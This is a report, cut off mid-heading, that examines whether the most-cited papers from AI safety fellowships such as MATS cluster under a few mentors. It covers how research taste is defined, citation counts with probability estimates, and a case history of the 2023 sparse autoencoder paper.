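# Mentors' Research Taste and the Most Influential Results of AI Safety Fellowships

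## How safety fellowships work and what research taste means

AI safety is research on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a funded programme in which an early-career researcher spends a few months on a project supervised by a senior researcher, the mentor. Fellows receive a stipend and a computing budget, and usually hope to publish a paper. A few of these papers became breakout results, meaning they drew unusually many citations, follow-up papers or prizes for when they were published. One explanation is that certain mentors have good research taste, roughly a sense of which problems and unexpected findings are worth pursuing, and that their fellows benefited from it. Testing this explanation requires knowing how the programmes match fellows with mentors and what research taste means.

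### MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Astra

MATS, whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, is the oldest of the three best-known programmes. It is an independent non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, and it has supported researchers since late 2021. In August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. The mentors come from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from smaller groups such as Redwood Research. Older documents call the participants "scholars".

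MATS groups its fellows into streams. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* defines a stream as a research agenda with one or more mentors, who guide fellows through related projects. In practice, a stream is a mentor or small team of mentors and their fellows in that cohort. In 2025, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, applicants filled in a pre-application and then applied separately to each stream they wanted. For the cohort starting in January 2027, applicants go through a central stage first. Applicants to the empirical track take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill, and those who pass choose and rank streams. Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often add interviews or work tests, and rank the applicants they want. A matching procedure combines both sets of rankings to give each successful applicant a single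 offer.

The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps when a project stalls. They submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium. MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that most projects take shape in the early weeks through discussion between fellow and mentor. Mentors differ a good deal in how directive they are, how often they meet their fellows, and whether they focus on broad framing or technical detail.

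Some streams add their own stage. Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs internally. He first takes a larger group through several weeks of online training, which ends in a two-week research sprint where participants work in pairs on one project. The sprint results largely decide who enters the main phase.

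After the main phase, MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's earlier work, and MATS accepts about 80% of applicants. MATS estimated in January 2026 that about three quarters of fellows continue into the extension, and that it makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy by that stage. A twelve-week fellowship can therefore cover a year of work, and a mentor's influence on the opening weeks may not extend to the finished paper.

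Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a programme whose mentors are all its own staff. Anthropic planned it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025, and aimed for each fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. The programme now lasts four months, and Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it further. According to Anthropic, the work mostly uses openly available models and public interfaces, so a fellow's results do not usually depend on access to the company's internal systems.

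Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. Its first cohort overlapped with MATS's winter programme of 2023–24. A second call followed in September 2025, which USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) passed on to doctoral students. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, the January 2026 cohort was scheduled to have a main programme until the end of March and an extension to June. The current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows here also have weekly meetings with a senior researcher and with a research manager. The mentor's organisation pitches projects at the start, then the fellow and mentor choose one together, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Constellation uses "stream" for a whole area, such as empirical research, but this report uses the word in its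 MATS sense.

The programmes overlap. Some of Astra's mentors, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, take part through fellowships that their employers run jointly with Constellation. A paper's mentor is therefore a better guide to how it was supervised than its programme. The programme's rules don't show where the research question came from either, because in all three programmes the mentor and fellow usually negotiate a project based on the mentor's agenda and the fellow's interests.

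### What research taste is

Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, and has written at length about what he thinks he gives them. In May 2025 he defined research taste as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions, where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. Choosing a problem is the most visible of these decisions. Others come up every week, such as whether a strange result is an insight or an artefact, whether an experiment will distinguish between two hypotheses, and which claim a messy set of findings supports.

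Nanda breaks taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick sense that a direction is promising or that an explanation is too neat. The conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field, which in interpretability means knowing how language models are built, what earlier work has established and what each technique can and cannot reveal. Researchers use this knowledge to work out why an intuition feels right, and sometimes to overrule the intuition. The strategic picture is an understanding of which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new. Conviction is the confidence to keep working through weeks of negative results. Nanda is wary of it because people tend to become confident well before their intuitions become accurate. He recommends staying confident enough to keep up momentum while periodically asking whether the project still deserves that confidence.

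He thinks talent helps, but that people mostly learn taste, and learn it slowly because they get little data. He compares this to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and improves with more examples. A researcher may find out within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but may need months to find out that a problem was a bad choice, and even then may not know whether the problem or the execution was at fault. So researchers' judgement of experiments improves much faster than their judgement of problems.

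A mentor can give a fellow feedback sooner than her own research would. Nanda compares a mentor's answers to labelled examples in machine learning, and contrasts them with the slow trial and error of doing the research oneself. The fellow should predict the mentor's answer before asking, then examine every wrong prediction and restate the mentor's reasoning until both agree on it. A fellow who brings five ideas to each weekly meeting hears sixty judgements in a twelve-week programme. Her own project tests only one choice of problem, and she may well not learn the result until after the programme has ended.

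Nanda also argues that taste takes years to acquire but little time to use, so mentors can apply theirs to fellows' projects. An hour and a half a week may be enough to steer a pair of fellows away from a dead end or towards a cleaner experiment, even if the fellows' own taste hardly changes. That would explain how a newcomer could write an influential paper within months, which improvement in the newcomer's own taste would not explain by itself. On a ten-point scale, fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort put the improvement in their taste at 1.35 points, compared with 1.53 for technical depth and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge. These are self-ratings over a few weeks, so they are weak evidence either way. Nanda's account draws on long experience, but it is not a measurement, and he is a mentor describing the value of mentors.

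Four years earlier, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had used the term more narrowly. His rough note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) describes taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He gives the same reason for its slow growth: testing an idea takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. His exercises provide much more feedback, though of lower quality. One is to list research ideas, have a respected mentor score each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Another is to watch what happens when someone else publishes an idea the researcher already had, which is painful but takes no effort. Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems and reading the history of science for cases where someone pursued a direction that contemporaries ignored.

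Olah's fifth exercise is in tension with the others, because it asks researchers to consider where the taste of their own circle, including their advisers, has been wrong in recent years. A fellow who learns to predict a mentor's scores perfectly will also reproduce the mentor's mistakes. Two researchers whose replies Olah collected went further. Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his errors came from heeding the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas others had dismissed. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, and noted that this could apply to his own advice. Olah saw much truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are not around to give advice. He also suspected that many doctoral students would struggle if they had to set their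 own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

The choice between the two definitions affects what would count as evidence. Under Olah's definition, a mentor's taste shows mainly in the question a project starts from. Nanda's also covers everything that happens afterwards, so a mentor could have contributed decisively to a paper even if the fellow came up with the question. This report uses Nanda's broader definition, though its drawback is that almost any useful remark from a mentor can pass for taste after the fact.

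### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is that breakout results from fellowships cluster under a few mentors, and that these mentors' research taste is the reason. Four mechanisms could explain the clustering.

The simplest way mentors' research taste can shape a fellow's work is that mentors supply the question. A fellow with twelve weeks and little knowledge of the field starts on a problem that someone with years of experience already thinks is important and feasible. Mentors may also give fast feedback, so that a project goes through more corrections in the same time. They may also drop weak ideas early, which is hard to do. Olah lists attachment to one direction among researchers' common failures, and a fellow who spends six weeks on a hopeless project has lost half of the main phase.

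Reputation is a fourth possible explanation, different in kind from the other three. Applicants know which mentors have supervised famous papers, and under MATS's matching procedure a mentor whom many strong applicants rank highly can choose among them. That mentor's stream would then produce good papers even if the mentor did nothing useful after making the offers. This would be a selection effect, in which results differ because some mentors receive stronger fellows. The number of applicants per place makes it a serious possibility. A defender of the claim can reply that recognising strong applicants takes judgement, and that the mentor's reputation came from good work. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that the mentor improved the paper.

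The rival view is that the fellows' own initiative drove the key projects. The fellow proposed the idea or noticed the anomaly, and the mentor approved it, helped with the writing and was listed as last author, as senior researchers usually are. The programmes' selection criteria make this plausible. Constellation looks for people who take ownership of ambiguous problems and resolve them independently, and notes that some mentors prefer fellows who already have strong research taste. MATS tests applicants to its empirical track for taste before any mentor reads their applications. So even if good taste produced a given result, it may have been the fellow's.

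Luck is another possible explanation, especially for papers that began with an unexpected observation, and more than one explanation can apply to the same project. Telling them apart requires knowing how the same fellow would have done with a different competent mentor. Nobody can rerun a fellowship, but a project's history can make some answers more plausible than others. Five questions help identify the relevant parts of that history.

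1. Who raised the question? A problem from the mentor's own list supports the claim, and one that the fellow carried into the programme supports the rival.
2. Who made the decisive observation? This is the finding without which the paper would have been ordinary, and the person who saw that it mattered may not be the one who ran the experiment.
3. How fast did feedback come? Daily exchanges with a mentor allow a kind of steering that a weekly hour does not.
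4. What was dropped? Abandoned projects and discarded framings rarely appear in papers, yet they are where a mentor's judgement about weak ideas would show.
5. What had the fellow done before? A fellow with strong earlier papers might have done well in any stream, which points towards selection.

The evidence comes from six cases from 2023 to 2025, all of them successes, which limits what it can prove. Suppose the mentor raised the research question in all six. If mentors do so in 90% of all fellowship projects, six out of six would occur by chance about 53% of the time, and we would learn almost nothing from it about why these papers did well. If mentors do so in only 30% of projects, the probability falls below one in a thousand, and the result would be striking. The six cases can't show which figure is closer to the truth. MATS describes projects that fellows and mentors scope together,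 which suggests that mentors often help shape the question.

The same gap affects the other questions. Unsuccessful projects may have had equally quick feedback from equally respected mentors, and mentors who dropped weak ideas may also have dropped good ones that never became papers. Accounts written after a success also tend to make the path to it look more deliberate than it was. The cases can still show how a mechanism worked in a particular project, and they can refute the strongest claims. For example, one well-documented breakout result that a fellow conceived and steered alone would disprove the claim that a mentor's taste is necessary. But even many successes under a mentor's direction could not show that the mentor's taste is sufficient, because the mentor's failures would still be missing from the count.

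## Whether influential results cluster under a few mentors

We should check whether breakout results cluster under a few mentors before asking whether the mentors' taste explains it. This count covers only MATS because MATS publishes citation counts for many of its fellows' papers.

MATS's overall totals are large but not very informative, partly because they are not broken down by mentor. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* credits its fellows with more than 220 publications, more than 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each. A few months earlier, in June 2026, a MATS call for applicants on the academic mailing list DMANET (2026) gave over 200 papers and over 12,300 citations. Citation counts rarely grow by half in one summer, so MATS probably changed what it counted or replaced an old figure.

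### The twelve most-cited papers from two cohorts

MATS lists 18 papers under its summer 2023 cohort, and its *Winter 2024* page lists 19 for the next one. MATS gives a citation count for each paper but doesn't name the index it used. Most entries have a 2026 date, which is probably when MATS last updated the count, since the papers are two or three years old. Using only these two cohorts means comparing papers of similar age.

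Twelve of the 37 papers have more than 100 citations, and the next has 88, so the table stops at twelve. It assigns each paper to its senior author, taken to be the last author listed. The citation counts are dated between 7 May and 17 August 2026.

| Subject of the paper | Citations | Senior author | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into readable features | 1,062 | Lee Sharkey | Cunningham |
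| Representation engineering, which reads and steers a model's internal states | 924 | Dan Hendrycks | Goel, Dombrowski |
| The reversal curse, a failure to learn facts in both directions | 461 | Owain Evans | Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann, Cooper Stickland |
| Models that favour their own writing when they grade text | 449 | Shi Feng | A. Panickssery |
| A test of hazardous knowledge in models | 390 | Dan Hendrycks | Dombrowski |
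| Debate between models as a way to find the truth | 244 | Ethan Perez | Valentine, Hughes |
| Cheap removal of a model's safety training | 173 | Jeffrey Ladish | Lermen |
| How models represent sentiment | 149 | Neel Nanda | Hollinsworth, Tigges |
| Tests of whether a model has really unlearned something | 140 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Lynch, Guo, Ewart |
| Transcoders, a tool for tracing a model's computations | 131 | Neel Nanda | Dunefsky, Chlenski |
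| Training against attacks on a model's internal states | 128 | Stephen Casper | Ewart, Lynch, Guo, Wu, Hebbar |
| Reasoning from facts seen only in training | 123 | Owain Evans | Berglund, Cooper Stickland, Kaufmann, Tong |

Nine senior authors share the twelve papers. Hendrycks, Evans and Nanda have two each (17%), so together they have half. Citations are more concentrated. Hendrycks has 30% of the papers' 4,374 citations, Sharkey 24% and Evans 13%, for a combined 68%. But the two most-cited papers account for 45% of the citations, so the 68% mostly reflects how well those two papers did.

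The assignments for the summer cohort are fairly reliable because a MATS retrospective names its 15 mentors, including Sharkey, Hendrycks, Evans, Perez, Ladish and Nanda. The other three assignments are based on author order. Casper is also the second-to-last author on the unlearning paper, so one could reasonably credit him with both that paper and his own, which would make four mentors with two papers each.

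A bigger problem is that the two cohort pages leave out several of the best-known MATS papers, including the paper on refusal by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, which Nanda supervised, and the papers on sycophancy (Perez), emergent misalignment (Evans) and activation engineering (Alexander Turner). Adding these four would give Evans and Nanda three papers each out of sixteen, and Hendrycks and Perez two each, so the top three mentors would still have half. This is only a rough check, because those four were chosen for being well known. MATS's h-index of 59 also suggests how much is missing. Only 16 of the 37 papers have at least 59 citations, so at least 43 others that do must come from elsewhere in MATS's output.

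### The share of fellows

A mentor who supervises a third of all fellows should have about a third of the most-cited papers even if he is no better than anyone else. The top three mentors account for half of these papers, which is therefore interesting only if they supervised much less than half of the fellows.

MATS hasn't published the number of fellows each mentor had in these cohorts. The best available substitute is the 57 fellows it names on the 37 papers. Nanda's stream accounts for 13 of them, Evans's for six and Hendrycks's for three (including one fellow on a paper where Hendrycks is the second-to-last author), for a total of 22, or 39%. If every named fellow had been equally likely to produce a top-twelve paper, these three mentors would have had between four and five of the twelve, rather than the six they had.

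The rates for the individual mentors look quite different from each other:

- Nanda has two top-twelve papers for 13 named fellows, which is below the overall rate of 12 papers for 57 fellows.
- Evans has two for six.
- Hendrycks has two for three, but fellows played a smaller part in them. His representation engineering paper has 21 authors, of whom two were MATS fellows, and the hazardous knowledge paper has more than 50 authors and one listed fellow. A fellow is first author of neither.

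Requiring a fellow as first author would cut the list to eight papers and remove Hendrycks. Evans and Nanda would then have two each, and four other senior authors one each.

These rates are too high for every mentor, because they leave out fellows whose projects produced no listed paper. The two cohorts had 123 places in total, so more than half of the fellows probably don't appear. The missing fellows may also be unevenly spread across mentors. Evans lists ten mentees who began in 2023. If all ten had come through MATS, his hit rate would fall from two in six to two in ten, but some did not. The cohort labels are also imprecise. MATS's *Winter 2023* counts Asa Cooper Stickland among the winter 2022–23 fellows and mentions his work on the reversal curse, which MATS lists under the following summer.

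MATS has surveyed its alumni about publication in general, rather than breakout results. It reports that 68% of the 72 respondents had published some alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. Only 46% of alumni answered, so those who had published may be over-represented. Among fellows who took the funded extension that began in spring 2024, MATS found that 75% had published in some form and that conferences had accepted 57% of the group's work. Publishing something is therefore the normal outcome of a fellowship. By contrast, only 20 different fellows appear on the twelve papers in the table, about one for every six places in the two cohorts.

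The only citation figures by cohort come from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned working analysis prepared to evaluate the 2026 admissions process, so they are provisional. The mean is 33 citations for fellows whose last cohort was the main phase of summer 2024, and about 2 for the most recent cohort covered, whose fellows had had roughly six months to publish. That gap is mostly due to the difference in time, so ranking mentors across all of MATS's cohorts would favour those who mentored in the early ones.

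### What chance alone gives

Even if every mentor were equally good, some would get more than one breakout result by luck. Suppose ten such results fall at random on 100 mentors with equal streams. The first result can land anywhere. The second avoids the first mentor with probability 99/100, the third avoids both earlier mentors with probability 98/100, and so on to the tenth. The probability that all ten land on different mentors is

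99/100 × 98/100 × … × 91/100 ≈ 0.63.

If ten results were assigned at random to 100 mentors, the probability that some mentor gets two or more would be about 37%. For three or more, there are 120 ways to pick three results out of ten, and any particular three land on the same mentor with probability 1/100 × 1/100. Multiplying gives 1.2%, slightly above the exact figure of about 1.1% because it counts a mentor with four results several times.

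Under these assumptions, two breakout results under one mentor would be unsurprising, while three would be striking. However, the assumptions are biased toward finding that mentors matter, for two reasons.

Differences in stream size make clustering more likely by chance. The probability that two results come from the same mentor's stream by chance is the sum of the squares of the mentors' shares of fellows. With 100 equal streams, that is 1%. If ten of the 100 mentors have five fellows each and the other ninety have one, it rises to 1.7%, and the chance that some mentor gets three or more results rises from about 1% to about 5%.

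Real streams differ in size, partly by design. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, when it expected to accept 80. MATS used ratings from 12 advisers and, for returning mentors, feedback from earlier fellows to decide how many fellows each mentor received. The median fellow was in a stream of three that winter and a stream of two the previous summer. Ten of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 had also taught in the previous cohort, so they supervised more fellows over time than a single cohort would suggest.

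The other reason is that there were far fewer mentors when the best-cited papers were written. MATS had supported only 26 mentors between its start in late 2021 and autumn 2023. MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport* reports about 90 fellows and 40 mentors in the summer 2024 cohort, and MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Papers from these larger cohorts have had less time to collect citations.

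The summer cohort in the table had 15 mentors and the winter cohort had 20, 16 of them new, for a total of at least 31 different people. The last row below uses twelve papers and 31 equal streams.

| Assumption | Some mentor gets two or more | Some mentor gets three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 results, 100 equal streams | 37% | 1% |
| 10 results, 100 streams, ten of them five times larger | 54% | 5% |
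| 12 results, 31 equal streams | 91% | 18% |

No mentor has three of the twelve papers. The top three mentors' share is also unremarkable, since they would hold at least half the papers about 28% of the time if the twelve fell at random on 31 equal streams. If Casper is credited with both of the papers he might claim, the twelve belong to eight mentors instead of nine, and eight or fewer would occur by chance about 8% of the time. That is more suggestive, but it depends on one debatable assignment and still assumes equal streams.

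The calculation also treats the twelve papers as independent, which they aren't. The same four fellows are on both of Evans's papers, and one fellow is on both of Hendrycks's. A team that has just had one success is more likely to have another, whoever supervises it. Nanda's two papers, by contrast, come from different pairs of fellows in different cohorts.

None of this shows that the mentors are equally good, because twelve papers are too few to detect even a large difference. If one of the 31 mentors were three times as likely as each of the others to produce a top-twelve paper, she would have about one of the twelve on average, and none about a third of the time.

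MATS's own selection of papers doesn't settle the question either. Its research page opens with six papers out of chronological order, then lists the rest from newest to oldest. The six cover sparse autoencoders, sycophancy, activation engineering, emergent misalignment, biases that models fail to mention, and a way to extract the hidden reasoning of commercial models. Judging by the author lists, six different people supervised them. This is weak evidence against clustering, because the selection is a choice about display rather than a ranking. Two of the six appeared in 2026 and had had little time to be influential, and an organisation that wants to attract applicants to many streams has a reason to show variety. Six papers drawn at random from 100 equal streams would also have six different supervisors about 86% of the time.

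### Whose paper it is

The activation engineering paper shows how much a count like this depends on the rule for giving credit. Its method changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the difference in its internal activity, and add it back in while the model writes, which pushes the text towards one of the two. MATS names three fellows on the paper, which came out in August 2023. They are Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Ulisse Mini.

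Turner, the fellows' mentor, is the first author, and the last author is Monte MacDiarmid, who wasn't a MATS mentor that summer. A rule that credits the last author would therefore pick someone who probably didn't supervise the fellows. A rule that credits the mentor would pick Turner, but he seems to have done much of the work himself, so the paper could equally be described as a senior researcher's project that three fellows helped with. It may be good evidence of Turner's taste in his own research, but it is weaker evidence of the mentor effect, which is the difference he made to what the same fellows would otherwise have produced.

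There is little evidence from the fellows. Turner lists steering vectors, as the technique is also known, first among his stream's research outputs, and dates the project to MATS's third cohort, in winter 2022–23. A fellow on the project recalls on the same page that Turner encouraged her to take her own ideas seriously and develop them. If that applies to this paper, some of the initiative was hers. But the page is meant to recruit applicants, so a fellow was unlikely to write there that the mentor did everything or nothing.

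Nina Panickssery, who took part in the summer 2023 cohort, published a related paper on a version of the technique for the Llama 2 models. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2024. MATS names Evan Hubinger as her mentor, while Turner includes the paper among his own stream's results, so anyone counting prizes by stream could fairly credit either mentor or both.

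Results from later cohorts in Turner's stream are also harder to credit to one mentor, because the stream has had two since early 2025. Alex Cloud, a fellow in summer 2024, became co-mentor in the next cohort, and one fellow on a 2025 paper about removing knowledge from models thanks Cloud, not Turner, for teaching him to design experiments and write. Turner says he gives each fellow about 45 minutes a week, and that fellows also have a team lunch and occasional meetings with Cloud. Turner's taste would be too simple an explanation if the stream produced a breakout result.

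Counting papers will also underrate some mentors. In its retrospective on summer 2023, MATS mentioned that some mentors play down research output and encourage fellows to change direction often, to help them develop better taste. A mentor who did this well would have few papers from the fellowship, and the benefit would appear later, in work credited to another supervisor.

### Concentration among fellows

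Impact could be concentrated in a few scholars rather than a few mentors. A reader of the same retrospective commented that the top one to three research outputs and the top one to five scholars, out of a cohort of 60, were probably responsible for most of the programme's impact. A member of the MATS team replied that the part about scholars was plausible and that MATS wanted to investigate it. MATS had designed its admissions around a similar belief. It described applicants' expected impact as long-tailed and said it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

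The reply was a guess made before any follow-up data existed, and by "impact" MATS mainly meant what fellows would do over their careers. It is also consistent with mentors mattering, since the top five scholars could all have had the same mentor. But if a few fellows produce most of the value, a mentor with two breakout papers may simply have had one of those fellows.

The table is at least consistent with this. Eight of its 20 fellows appear on two papers each. Each fellow's pair is either both of Evans's papers, both of Hendrycks's, or the two papers on unlearning and attacks on internal states. The mentor and the fellows share the same two papers in each pair, so the count can't separate the mentor's success from the fellows'. One of the eight, Meg Tong, is also the MATS fellow on the sycophancy paper, which Perez supervised.

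## The sparse autoencoder paper of 2023

The sparse autoencoder paper is the most cited in the count above. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs led it as equal contributors, with Robert Huben and their supervisor, Lee Sharkey. The project began before Cunningham's MATS fellowship did.

### The problem and the method

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, its activations. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so we learn little about what the model is doing from knowing that a neuron is active.

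In 2022, Anthropic researchers suggested an explanation they called superposition. A model represents many features of a text, such as whether it contains legal terms or whether a bracket is still open. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, but each can have its own direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. The directions overlap, so features interfere with each other. This does little harm if only a few features are active at once, as the hypothesis assumes.

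A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small neural network that tries to recover these directions. It takes in the activations x, passes them through a hidden layer that is usually wider than x, and rebuilds x from that layer. During training, a penalty keeps most of the hidden layer at zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each x using a few active units. Ideally, each unit then corresponds to one feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, computed the hidden layer c and the reconstruction x̂ like this:

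c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of M are the directions the researchers are looking for. Training minimises the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term adds up the values in c and multiplies the total by α, a constant that sets how much sparsity matters.

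For a single feature with α set to 1, the best guess g for a true activation of 2 minimises (2 − g)² + g, which gives 1.5. For a true activation of 0.4, the best guess is 0. The penalty therefore produces sparsity by removing weak activations completely, but it also makes the autoencoder underestimate strong ones. Sharkey later listed this underestimation among the method's unsolved problems.

### What the authors tested

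They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models from EleutherAI. Each training run used 5 to 50 million lists of activations and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Most of the experiments used the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" measured how interpretable a feature was with a scoring procedure that OpenAI had recently published. GPT-4 wrote a description of the feature based on five passages where it was very active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity in ten other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Across 150 features per method, the autoencoder's features scored higher on average in the early layers than individual dimensions of the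 residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers. Independent component analysis did about as well by layer 4, and there was almost no improvement in the last layer.

Individual features often had modest scores. The first five in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

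Another experiment tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. If Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should predict that Bob receives it. The researchers ran the model on a version with a different name in place of Bob, then copied feature activations from that run into the original one. Copying a few features moved the prediction further towards the new name than copying the same number of principal components. One individual feature responded almost only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next.

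The reconstructions left out a lot, though. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's version raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, from 25 to 40. Results were also mixed in the layers made of neurons, where many learned features never became active. The evidence supports the claim that sparse autoencoders found more interpretable units than the alternatives in parts of two small models. It doesn't show that they found all the features, and the paper doesn't claim that they did.

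### From the interim report to the paper

The project grew out of work at Conjecture, an AI safety company, where Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in late 2022. They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could check whether a method found the right ones. To their slight surprise, a very simple autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered almost all of the features. The results on a small language model looked too different from the artificial case for them to draw conclusions.

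The team published early so that others could build on the finding, but they weren't sure how far to pursue it themselves. They worried that applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training those models, and building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive. On 30 April 2023, Sharkey (2023) wrote in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* that the team had had little time for the project since the interim report. The accompanying slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, *Minor sparse coding update*, covered work from January and February on a tiny language model. The next steps they listed included larger models and comparisons with neurons and random directions, both of which appear in the September paper.

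Cunningham and Riggs soon took up the project. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they reproduced the experiments on artificial data in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), with Sharkey answering their questions, and released their own code. They planned to use automated interpretability to check whether the features were easier to interpret than neurons, then to try larger models. They wrote that they would continue "in the lead-up to SERI MATS", as the programme was then called, so at least one of them already expected to take part.

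A couple of weeks later they had also reproduced Conjecture's results on a small language model, as Cunningham reported in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, and had fixed a mistake in the method. In the interim report, Conjecture had divided the penalty by the number of features the autoencoder could learn. The best penalty therefore changed with that number, and researchers had to search for both at once. Without the division, one penalty worked for a wide range of sizes. A commenter on the interim report had suspected the division, and Sharkey had confirmed it and defended it as practical. He later called his choice "pretty silly" and credited Riggs, as far as he remembered, with finding the problem. Cunningham's post illustrated the problem with a diagram by Huben.

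In the same post, the group invited anyone interested to join its discussion thread at EleutherAI and asked for a few thousand dollars to pay for automated scoring.

Riggs then looked at individual features by hand. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, he described in detail a feature that responded to dollar signs in mathematical notation but much less to dollar signs in front of sums of money. He spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features that looked most reliable. He thanked Neel Nanda for pushing him to be more exact.

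Cunningham ran the systematic comparison during his fellowship, and his post *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* is labeled as part of MATS's summer 2023 cohort. The learned features did well in a layer of neurons, but in the residual stream they scored no better than the individual dimensions, which he found disappointing. He then scored the most active passages and the random passages separately, and the learned features scored higher on both. The combined score had been misleading because some dimensions stay active throughout a passage, so a vague description can distinguish a strongly active passage from a random one without explaining the variation within it. Choosing a new measure after a bad result is risky, but by September the learned features also led on the combined score in most layers.

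Cunningham and colleagues posted the paper on 15 September 2023, less than five months after Sharkey's update.

### Inside or outside the programme

The group mostly formed outside MATS. MATS names Cunningham as the only fellow on the paper, although it lists Ewart as a fellow on two later papers. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs all listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research. Riggs and Huben had grants from other funders, and EleutherAI and OpenAI helped with computing and model credits. EleutherAI also lists the paper among its publications.

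MATS doesn't name Cunningham's mentor, and neither does he in his post. It was very probably Sharkey, who was a MATS mentor that summer and says he supervised the project. Huben is the first author of the version published at ICLR, a major machine learning conference (Huben, Cunningham, et al., 2024), so counting only papers with a fellow as first author would include one version and exclude the other.

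### Mentor or fellows

Sharkey and his colleagues at Conjecture raised the question, at least in the form the paper took up. Sparse coding was decades old, and other researchers had applied a version of it to a language model in 2021, but Conjecture added evidence that a very simple version might be enough. Sharkey's post was public, so any reader could have acted on it, and Cunningham and Riggs were already working on the question before the fellowship. His role was therefore different from that of a mentor who steers a new fellow towards a good problem in the first week.

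The decisive observation is harder to credit. Conjecture had published about nine months earlier that a simple autoencoder recovers known features, but couldn't say whether this held for real language models. I would give more weight to the finding, from Riggs's and Cunningham's work, that the features of a real model were measurably easier to interpret than the alternatives.

Feedback seems to have been quick, although nobody recorded how often Sharkey met the group. He answered questions and commented on drafts. So did many others, including Huben before he became a co-author, because the group published its results every few weeks and discussed them in an open channel. Fast feedback probably helped, but much of it didn't depend on a particular mentor.

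There is little sign that Sharkey improved the project by making the group drop weak ideas. The group gave up on one method of linking features in neighbouring layers, which found no meaningful connections, and concentrated on the residual stream, an option the interim report had mentioned. More interestingly, the project itself was nearly passed over. Sharkey's team had doubts about its cost and little time for it, while Cunningham and Riggs made it their priority.

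The best evidence in Cunningham's earlier record is the replication. He and Riggs rebuilt unpublished code, reproduced the results on artificial data and a small language model, and helped correct the original method. Someone who could do this might well have produced a good paper in another stream, so a selection effect is plausible. But the replication doesn't clearly show what he could do alone, because Sharkey was already helping.

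I think Sharkey deserves real credit for the question and less for what happened during the fellowship. If MATS had rejected Cunningham, the group would still have had the question, the code, four other authors and Sharkey's interest, but less of Cunningham's time, which may have been the programme's main contribution. The fellows' initiative explains why this group wrote the paper, but the idea wasn't theirs, so the case doesn't refute the claim that a mentor's taste is necessary.

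### Several groups with the same question

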